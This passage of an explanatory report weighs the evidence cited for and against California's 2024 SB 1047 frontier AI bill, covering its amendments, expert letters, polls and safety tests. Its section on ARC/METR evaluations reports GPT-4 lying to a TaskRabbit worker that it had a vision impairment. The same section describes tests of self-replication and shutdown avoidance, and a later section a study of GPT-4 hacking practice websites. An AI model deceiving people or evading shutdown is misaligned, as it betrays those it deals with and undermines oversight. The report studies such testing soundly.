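# The evidence cited for and against California's SB 1047

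## What SB 1047 proposed and where the arguments were recorded

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". By then, supporters and opponents had spent nearly eight months offering evidence. Much of it reached lawmakers through letters, two-minute speeches and reports by legislative staff.

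### Sponsors, opponents and votes

In the California legislature, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, tied to a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, whose testimony focused on the market power of big technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth movement. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists four legislators behind the bill, all Democrats.

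The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff report on the March text, lists 41 supporters, including the bill's sponsors. Many are small AI companies or AI safety groups. The nine listed opponents are all industry or business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear on neither list. By June, the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the National Federation of Independent Business had joined the opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it.

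Legislative staff wrote twelve analyses of the bill as it moved through the Legislature. The dates and counts below come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official history.

| Staff analysis dated | Prepared for | Vote that followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 29 | Senate Judiciary | 9–0, April 2 |
| April 19 | Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0, April 23 |
| May 3 and May 16 | Senate Appropriations | 5–0, May 16 |
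| May 20 | Senate floor | 32–1, May 21 |
| June 17 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0, June 18 |
| July 1 | Assembly Judiciary | 9–1, July 2 |
| August 5 | Assembly Appropriations | 11–3, August 15 |
| August 21 and 23 | Assembly floor | 48–16, August 28 |
| August 28 | Senate floor, on the Assembly's changes | 30–9, August 29 |
| October 10 | Senate floor, after the veto | none |

One senator voted against the bill in May and nine did in August, although Wiener had conceded several of the opponents' points by then. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote on August 28, according to FastDemocracy. Newsom had until September 30 to act, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), and he did so on September 29.

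### Which models and which harms

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, usually with far less compute.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" by both training compute and cost. A model qualified mainly by being trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The compute threshold matched one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Assembly staff estimated that it was roughly ten times what the most advanced models of the day had used. A developer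 could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

The bill would have covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost thresholds. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds each year, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. If the cost of training a model with 10^27 operations fell to $60 million, the law would not have covered that model until the Legislature amended it. Assembly staff pointed out this possibility in June.

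The duties also applied to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out cheaper modifications. This looks like a drafting error, because other clauses required the developer to plan for post-training modifications of every kind.

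"Critical harm" was the bill's term for what all this should prevent. It meant one of the following, where a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
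- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill therefore focused on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and public information. The words "ordinary person" were added in August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives an example to explain their purpose. A model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon would still fall under the definition, even though each paper was public. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so the overview gives the sponsors' reading.

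### What a developer would have had to do

The bill required developers to have cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", before they started training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines.

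The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out precautions, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

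Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It did not require developers to get a licence or advance permission from the state.

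Other duties continued afterwards. From January 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees could report concerns about critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover.

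SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about twelve days.

Only the Attorney General could sue for breaches of the safety duties. Civil penalties applied where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the cost threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully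 the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models.

### How the text changed

SB 1047 went through twelve printed versions, and many of the best-known objections were to wording that was later removed. The table compares the March 20 text, the text as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote it in June, and the final August text. The June column follows the committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

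| | March | June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; fine-tuning from 3×10^25 | Same, plus a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| Safety standard | "Positive safety determination", or else full precautions | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Overseer | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division moved under a new five-member board | Division abolished; nine-member board and an existing agency |
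| False certification | Perjury | Perjury, until the August changes | No new criminal liability |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Mandatory from 2028 | Annual from 2026 |
| Civil penalties | No harm required | No harm required | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

A positive safety determination was a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes. A developer that certified this finding under penalty of perjury would be exempt from most of the duties. By late April, the bill's name for this exemption had changed to "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly committee removed it, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same basic duties.

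In August, the bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." Instead of having to vouch for a result, developers would have to act as a reasonable person would in the same position, which is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Critics who said that no developer could guarantee a model's safety had a stronger case against the June wording than against the August wording.

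Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the bill's perjury provisions had been reduced to civil penalties for false statements. Calvin added that existing California law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply.

The March definition of a covered model set no minimum dollar cost. Its "similar performance" clause could have covered cheaper models as training became more efficient, so warnings about startups were better founded in the spring than they were for the final text. Other changes did not favour industry. Audits became mandatory in the June version, and the final text made them start two years earlier.

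### Who wrote the evidence down, and who checked it

A committee analysis, written by committee staff, explains a bill, quotes letters from both sides and often recommends amendments. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the staff who write these analyses are lawyers. The committee's *Consent Calendar* (2024) lists a chief counsel, a deputy chief counsel and three staff counsel. The initials on the SB 1047 analysis, CK, match those of the deputy, Christian Kurpiewski.

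Of the twelve analyses, those for the Senate Judiciary and Assembly Privacy committees are the most useful for tracing who claimed what. Both quote the letters at length, and both committees post the full text on their websites. Press coverage quoted parts of other analyses. For example, California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate* quoted the July analysis for Assembly Judiciary on the "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges" of AI.

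Senate staff did check claims about what the bill said. In the spring a business coalition led by CalChamber objected that the bill required developers to make a positive safety determination before training a model, which they could not do without training it. Staff concluded from the text that a developer had only to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it could still train the model, provided that it put precautions in place and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) was still telling its members that the bill required the positive determination itself.

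The argument was made again in June, in almost the same words, against the limited duty exemption. This time the Assembly staff agreed and recommended deleting the exemption. The two committees were answering slightly different questions. The Senate staff were right that a developer could train a model without the finding, but the bill still invited developers to certify a model's safety before the model existed.

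Staff checked facts about AI less thoroughly. They ran no tests and mostly cited what others had published. For the size of GPT-4's training data, the Assembly analysis relied on a leak posted on Twitter, with a warning that the figures "may not be entirely reliable". For the compute behind current models, it cited the blog of Factorial Funds, an investment firm. The analysis also copied several pages of background from the Senate analysis, including open letters and expert statements, so an item that appears in both counts as one piece of evidence.

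The letters are advocacy written by sponsors, trade associations and other interested groups, and nobody verifies them before they go into the analyses. Both analyses also include the same statement from Wiener, the bill's author.

Hearings left very little time for evidence. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June 18 hearing, records the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limiting each side to two witnesses with two minutes each, and everyone else to their name, affiliation and position. Some of the more useful testimony came in answer to members' questions. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test models for dangerous abilities, answered a question about what such testing involves, and told the committee that METR takes no position on legislation.

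The June hearing also took place before many people had absorbed the rewrite. CalChamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, began by saying that the organisation was still reviewing the amendments. The committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, had not had time to hear from everyone affected, and Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timetable. At the April hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Senator Scott Wilk said of the subject that "a lot of this is over our heads", but he voted for the bill, preferring to err on the side of safety. CalChamber's witness at that hearing attacked "positive safety determinations", while Wiener was already using the new name for them. On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee had 315 bills to consider in one sitting, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024).

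Supporters' testimony needs the same caution as opponents'. Wiener told the June committee that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. According to the staff analysis of that text, courts could also issue orders in response to an imminent threat, and civil penalties required neither harm nor an imminent threat. Calvin's overview lists the limit on penalties as a change made in August, and even that limit was less restrictive than the one Wiener had described.

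Unlike the other documents, the veto message came after the last hearing, so no committee staff analysed it beforehand and no opposing witness answered it. In it, Newsom faulted the bill for regulating models by size and cost and for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a phrase he did not define. The Legislature did not override the veto. Newsom then convened a Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to work out a different framework, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of SB 53, Wiener's follow-up bill.

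## Expert warnings, employee letters and opinion polls

Most of what legislators read about the danger of AI was the opinion of well-known people, rather than the measurements and test results that Newsom's phrase "empirical evidence and science" suggests. Opponents of the bill also cited such opinions later in the year, and both sides commissioned polls.

### What committee staff relied on

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee based their case for concern on three documents. The first was the Asilomar Principles, 23 aims for AI research from a 2017 conference in California. About 1,200 experts endorsed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the physicist Stephen Hawking, as did the Legislature in 2018. Staff added emphasis to the line about risks that are "potentially catastrophic or existential". The second was the open letter of March 2023, in which the computer scientist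 Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The third was a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI.

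The extinction statement appears three times in the 38-page analysis: in the background section, in staff's answer to an opponent, and in a letter from one of the bill's sponsors. That sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute, which published both the pause letter and the Asilomar Principles, was on the list of the bill's supporters. All three documents came from groups that wanted the bill to pass. Staff never pointed this out, though a careful reader could work it out from the names.

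Staff relied most on the signatures when answering the Chamber of Progress, which had written that the bill made developers guard against "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Staff replied that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said the opposite, and quoted the extinction statement again. They also cited Hinton, who called SB 1047 "a very sensible approach", and Bengio, who called it practical and a major step toward the rules he had been recommending.

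This is a fair answer, because "no basis in reality" is too strong if the people who invented a technology and the people who sell it both say they fear it. But neither side offered a fact about what any model could do. The closest thing in the analysis was METR's warning, in the sponsor's letter, that newer models needed careful checking.

In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter published earlier that month by current and former employees of AI companies. Staff credited the letter to people from OpenAI, although the signatories described themselves as coming from "frontier AI companies". The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Staff echoed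 that last phrase on the next page, where they called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of such a risk. Later in the analysis, they wrote that models at the bill's compute threshold might turn out to be completely harmless.

The employees were asking their companies for more openness, not asking legislators to pass SB 1047. Of the letter's claims, the one they knew best first-hand was that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. This claim supports the bill's whistleblower protections more directly than its testing rules.

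Neither analysis cites a survey of AI researchers. An open letter lists the people who signed it, but not those who refused or never saw it. The two analyses therefore show that many eminent researchers were worried, but not how common that worry was in the field.

### Scientists against the bill

In July, Fortune (2024) described the fight as one between AI safety experts and some of the top venture capitalists in technology. That description no longer fit after August 6, when the same magazine published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024) by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In the spring, Senate staff had supported the bill's proposed public computing cluster by quoting Li on how far public research lagged behind industry.

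Li called SB 1047 well-meaning but predicted it would have "significant unintended consequences". Li worried mainly about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Li expected the bill's penalties and restrictions to hold back that work across the country and to do the most damage to those already at a disadvantage. In the text published by Fortune China (2024), Li also called legislation essential to the safe development of AI and offered to work with Wiener on a different bill.

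Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed SB 1047. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, both of whom supported the bill. *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), an opinion article published in TIME on August 29, said enacting it would be "a grave mistake". Academics also opposed the bill in *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which had 228 signatories, headed by the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. They wanted regulation "grounded in evidence" and thought the bill did not meet that standard, though their own objection was a forecast that it would stifle open-source development and discourage investors.

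Supporters of the bill answered Li quickly. Bengio replied in Fortune nine days later with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), expressing enormous respect for Li's science but disagreeing about the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through Li's article claim by claim in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Marcus wrote that developers would not have had to predict every use of a model, because the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a short list of very serious harms.

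Some of this dispute could be settled without expertise in AI. Li warned that a "kill switch" requirement would hurt open-source developers, but the Assembly committee had narrowed that requirement in June, two months before Li's article, so that it applied only to copies the developer controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Wiener cited this change as proof that he had listened to the open-source community. Li's broader worry is harder to dismiss, since a developer who released a model openly would still have had to plan for what other people might do with modified copies. The think tank Brookings (2024) attributed the wider dispute partly to different philosophies of regulation and partly to possible misrepresentations of the bill's text.

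### Who had something to gain

Opponents soon used Li's article as evidence of expert opinion, as Senate staff had used the extinction statement. CalChamber summarised it the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California cited it on August 15 in asking Newsom for a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited it a day later and described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". The article and the three documents that drew on it presented only one scientist's opinion.

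The journalist Garrison Lovely, who favoured the bill, pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress had mentioned Li's AI startup, or that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, was leading the campaign against SB 1047. After the veto, Fortune reported that the startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and that Newsom wanted Li to lead a group drafting new guardrails.

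Readers should have known about the investment, but its importance is easy to overstate. The bill would have covered World Labs only if the company spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model, over two fifths of all the money it had raised. The bill was a clearer threat to the investor's other holdings, including a stake in OpenAI, than to Li's company.

Some supporters also had ties to the AI industry. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, helped write the bill and advised Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety. Musk endorsed the bill on August 26, days after he and Hendrycks had talked about it, according to Lovely's report in The American Prospect. xAI competed with OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

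On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in favour of SB 1047, according to Wikipedia's article on the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so some signatories were contradicting their own employers. An employee who publicly supports a law that the company says will hurt it has little to gain, and knows more than most outsiders about how the company treats safety. This makes the letter harder to dismiss than a statement from a sponsor or a trade association. But as is usual with open letters, nobody counted those who disagreed, and the five companies employed many thousands of people. Some signatories had already left, so they were risking less.

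Not all of the people who took sides on SB 1047 reached their positions independently. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said that the bill "became a litmus test", a way of telling which camp someone belonged to. When people take their position from their camp, a legislator learns much less from the tenth endorsement than from the first.

### From a warning to a vote

Supporters never set out the whole argument from expert testimony. To get from the open letters to a vote for the bill, one needs roughly these steps:

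1. The signatories know a great deal about AI.
2. They believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. Their belief is a good reason for other people to think the danger is real.
4. The danger would come from the models the bill covers, and soon enough for the law to matter.
5. The bill would reduce that danger at an acceptable cost.
6. The Legislature should therefore pass it.

The signatories' knowledge is mostly not in doubt, although Hawking and Wozniak made their names in other fields. The extinction statement is vaguer about their beliefs than it first appears. It gives no probability, date or type of model, so people who put the chance of extinction at one percent or at fifty percent could all sign it.

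Another problem with deferring to experts is that people who understand how a system works may still be poor at forecasting what its successors will do. When endorsing the bill, Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, Hinton included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. That is equally a reason to be careful with AI and with forecasts about it, whether the experts making them are worried or relaxed.

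The general statements do not support the fourth step, because they neither link the danger to models above the bill's compute threshold nor show that audits and safety protocols would help. Senate staff cited the signatures, but could not have predicted from them how the signatories' companies would respond to SB 1047. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. OpenAI then opposed the bill, Google published letters against it, and Anthropic stopped just short of endorsing it. Perhaps the companies thought it was a bad bill, or perhaps their concern weakened once a law was going to cost them money.

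The endorsements by Hinton and Bengio are better evidence because they are about this bill. However, the versions that Senate staff quoted concerned the March text, which lawmakers later changed heavily, though Bengio renewed his endorsement in August. The endorsements also involve questions of law and business, such as whether a fine of 10 percent of training costs would change how a company behaves. Computer scientists have less authority on these questions than on whether larger models might help someone build a weapon, which is partly a question about computers. The same limit applies to Li's prediction about the American AI industry.

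Most of the scientists on the two sides did not disagree about the danger, though LeCun had long dismissed the fear of extinction. Li objected to the remedy. The staff's list of eminent signatories is a reply to the Chamber of Progress's denial of the danger, but it is irrelevant to Li's argument.

A legislator with no training in AI could have checked claims about the bill against its text, which would have settled the claim about the kill switch. Counting each opinion once, however many letters quoted it, would have reduced the evidence on both sides. Legislators could also have asked the experts how likely a catastrophe was, by when, and which test result would change their minds. None of the statements that staff quoted from Hinton, Bengio or the open letters includes any of this information.

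### The rival polls

Polls can measure whether voters would accept a law, though not whether AI is dangerous. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent across polls, depending largely on what respondents had just read.

The highest support figures came from polls commissioned by the bill's sponsors. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, described the bill as requiring companies to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards. The description included no objections and did not mention costs. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll for another sponsor, used almost the same description and found that 80 percent thought Newsom should sign the bill. The sponsor put that figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047*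 (2024). YouGov had not offered "not sure" as an answer to that question. In a July poll of Californians that did, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent chose "not sure".

The July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), was run by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. Its question included arguments from both sides, including opponents' fear that the law would drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. It also described opponents as accusing the other side of "fear mongering", which may have made them sound less reasonable. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* (2024), conducted in early August, found somewhat more support. Respondents also wanted to keep the proposed Frontier Model Division (56 to 16 percent) and to stop companies redacting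 their published safety protocols (51 to 25 percent). The final bill sent to Newsom dropped the division and allowed redactions, so it differed from the version these respondents supported.

CalChamber's poll gave the opposite result. Its questions are in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Respondents first read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would set up a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The poll did not mention safety testing or catastrophic harm.

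The bill included the agency when the poll went out, but the agency's powers were narrower than the question implied. The sentence about startups was badly misleading, because the bill's cost thresholds exceeded a small startup's budget and only a court could impose a penalty. CalChamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's language on penalties. CalChamber had given the result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the questions. Even with this wording, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

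The best test of the polls' wording came in September. After critics attacked its earlier polls, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They published the result as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024). Respondents read a short account of the bill's requirements, the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue. They then read that opponents feared concentration of power in the industry and harm to open-source AI, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons.

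| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | For only | 77% / not reported |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% / 20% |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Both sides | 65% / 25% |
| Rosenblatt, for CalChamber | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% / 46% |
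| YouGov | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | For only | 78% / 12% |
| AIPI, with Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides, agreed wording | 62% / 25% |

The September poll, which found 62 percent support, deserves the most weight because an opponent of the bill helped write the question. It suggests that a clear majority of Californians favoured SB 1047 after hearing a brief case on each side. It also casts some doubt on the claim in Lovely's *Californians Want Controls on AI* (2024) that support had been growing. Support in AIPI's own polls rose from 59 to 65 percent, and then to 70 percent in late August, but the rise from 59 to 65 is within the polls' margins of error, and the September result was lower than the August one.

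CalChamber's respondents preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 to 25 percent. In the jointly written poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government even then. These answers are compatible, because a voter can prefer a national law and still want a state law while there is no national one.

Ball and AIPI also tested the kind of evidence that Senate staff had used. After a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent of respondents sided with supporters of the bill and 28 percent with opponents. Another question named Hinton, Bengio and Musk as supporters, and Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed and unnamed academics as critics. Supporters led by 48 to 33 percent on that question. The questions differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the drop, but there is no sign that mentioning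 Hinton and Bengio increased support for the bill.

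## Test results and estimates of catastrophic harm

Besides endorsements, Wiener cited safety testing by AI developers and independent auditors. In a statement reprinted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he said this testing suggested that current models had no hazardous capabilities yet, but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action made the same concession at the June hearing, describing "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may", according to CalMatters. Both sides therefore largely agreed that the models of early 2024 did not pose these risks, but disagreed about what could be learned about later models by testing them.

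### The tests behind the "warning signs"

Wiener's statement did not name a test or an auditor. The Center for AI Safety's letter to the committee was more specific and quoted METR. METR had written that for systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4, developers needed to check carefully that new models could not replicate by themselves or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

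The quotation comes from METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, published on March 17, 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Senate staff reprinted the quotation a year later. METR, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether a model could gain money or computing power, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. The team gave each model software for running code and planning over many steps, while a person supervised.

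The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring a human through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 completed parts of these tasks. When a TaskRabbit worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. But the researchers concluded that neither model could replicate on its own.

The underlying result was therefore negative, and it did not concern biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. It came closest to the bill's clause on models that act with little human oversight. ARC had also tested early versions without fine-tuning them for the tasks, so the final models might have done better. METR's sentence was a judgement by people who had just run the tests and were no longer sure that the next model would fail them. Their doubt is a good reason to run the tests again, but it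 does not measure how dangerous a model is.

The Senate analysis also quoted Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that outside experts had probed GPT-4 for problems, including information about unconventional weapons. Altman did not give the results, but OpenAI had published some of them in its GPT-4 safety report, which Wiener cited later in the year. The testers found that GPT-4 could collect public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. They did not run a controlled comparison with people using a search engine.

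METR's Chris Painter was the only specialist in testing models for hazardous capabilities who spoke at the June hearing. He reported no findings about any model, and nobody on the committee asked what the tests had found so far. He estimated that testing the models of the day would take "single-digit weeks" to produce early evidence that a hazardous capability was absent. He put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million, or at most a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

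### What the members of Congress cited

The most detailed criticism of the evidence came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already causing harm. Lofgren also called the science of AI safety too immature to support the bill's tests. Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, repeated both points to Newsom on August 15, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

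For the claim about mass casualties, Lofgren cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They reviewed earlier research on the misuse of models that anyone can download and found that most of it failed to show how much danger those models added to what people could already do with closed models or a web search. This supports Lofgren's claim that there was little evidence, but it does not show that the danger is small. The paper was also about open release, which is only part of what SB 1047 covered.

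Lofgren's other main source was a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The agency thought the evidence was too weak to settle whether to restrict open models, so it advised the government not to restrict them for the time being and to monitor them instead.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) tried again on August 19, in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They wrote that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, and they cited three more sources:

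- congressional testimony from October 2023 by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said contradicted many of the bill's assumptions;
- a 2020 workshop paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, cited for disagreement about what AI safety covers;
- a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, which they said had "debunked" reports of emergent abilities in language models.

None of the three papers tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The most relevant, by Schaeffer and colleagues, gives the letter little support. Other researchers had reported that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the tests, and that the same models improve smoothly under a finer score. They did not dispute that larger models perform better. If improvement is smooth, tests of today's models should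 give better warning about future ones, which was closer to Wiener's position than to Lofgren's.

Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument about the remedy. They wrote that a biological weapon needs physical materials and equipment, so federal rules should control those. Such controls would work whichever model an attacker used, including one released in another state. They would not prevent cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

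NetChoice (2024) and seven other industry groups went further than the members of Congress, telling Newsom that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical". They correctly said that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted a claim from a ScienceDaily news item that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". That claim concerns models that develop dangerous aims or abilities by themselves, but a person who uses a model to plan an attack needs only the abilities the model already has.

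NetChoice's letter quoted the eight members of Congress, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's first letter in its veto request. Neither citation added evidence beyond what Lofgren had supplied.

Supporters responded with their own evidence, although much of it was also expert opinion. Wiener replied to Lofgren that the bill was about tangible threats such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios. One expert who had tested a model intensively had told reporters that such tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year. *Setting the Record Straight*, which Gandhi wrote for Encode Justice, said that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". It said that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking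 capabilities".

Gandhi did not name the hacking study, but the description fits one that Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois released in February 2024. They gave several models a web browser and other tools, then had them attack 15 practice websites, each with a known weakness. GPT-4 broke into 11 of them within five attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, broke into one, and the open-source models broke into none. The study measured a relevant skill, and was probably the best such measurement that either side mentioned, but the practice sites were very different from a defended power grid.

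### Marginal risk and two missing studies

The argument about biology depends on marginal risk, which is how much access to a model raises the chance of a given harm. The March text of SB 1047 already used this idea, treating a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

Estimating marginal risk requires a comparison group that does the same task without the model. Two well-known studies from January 2024 included such a group.

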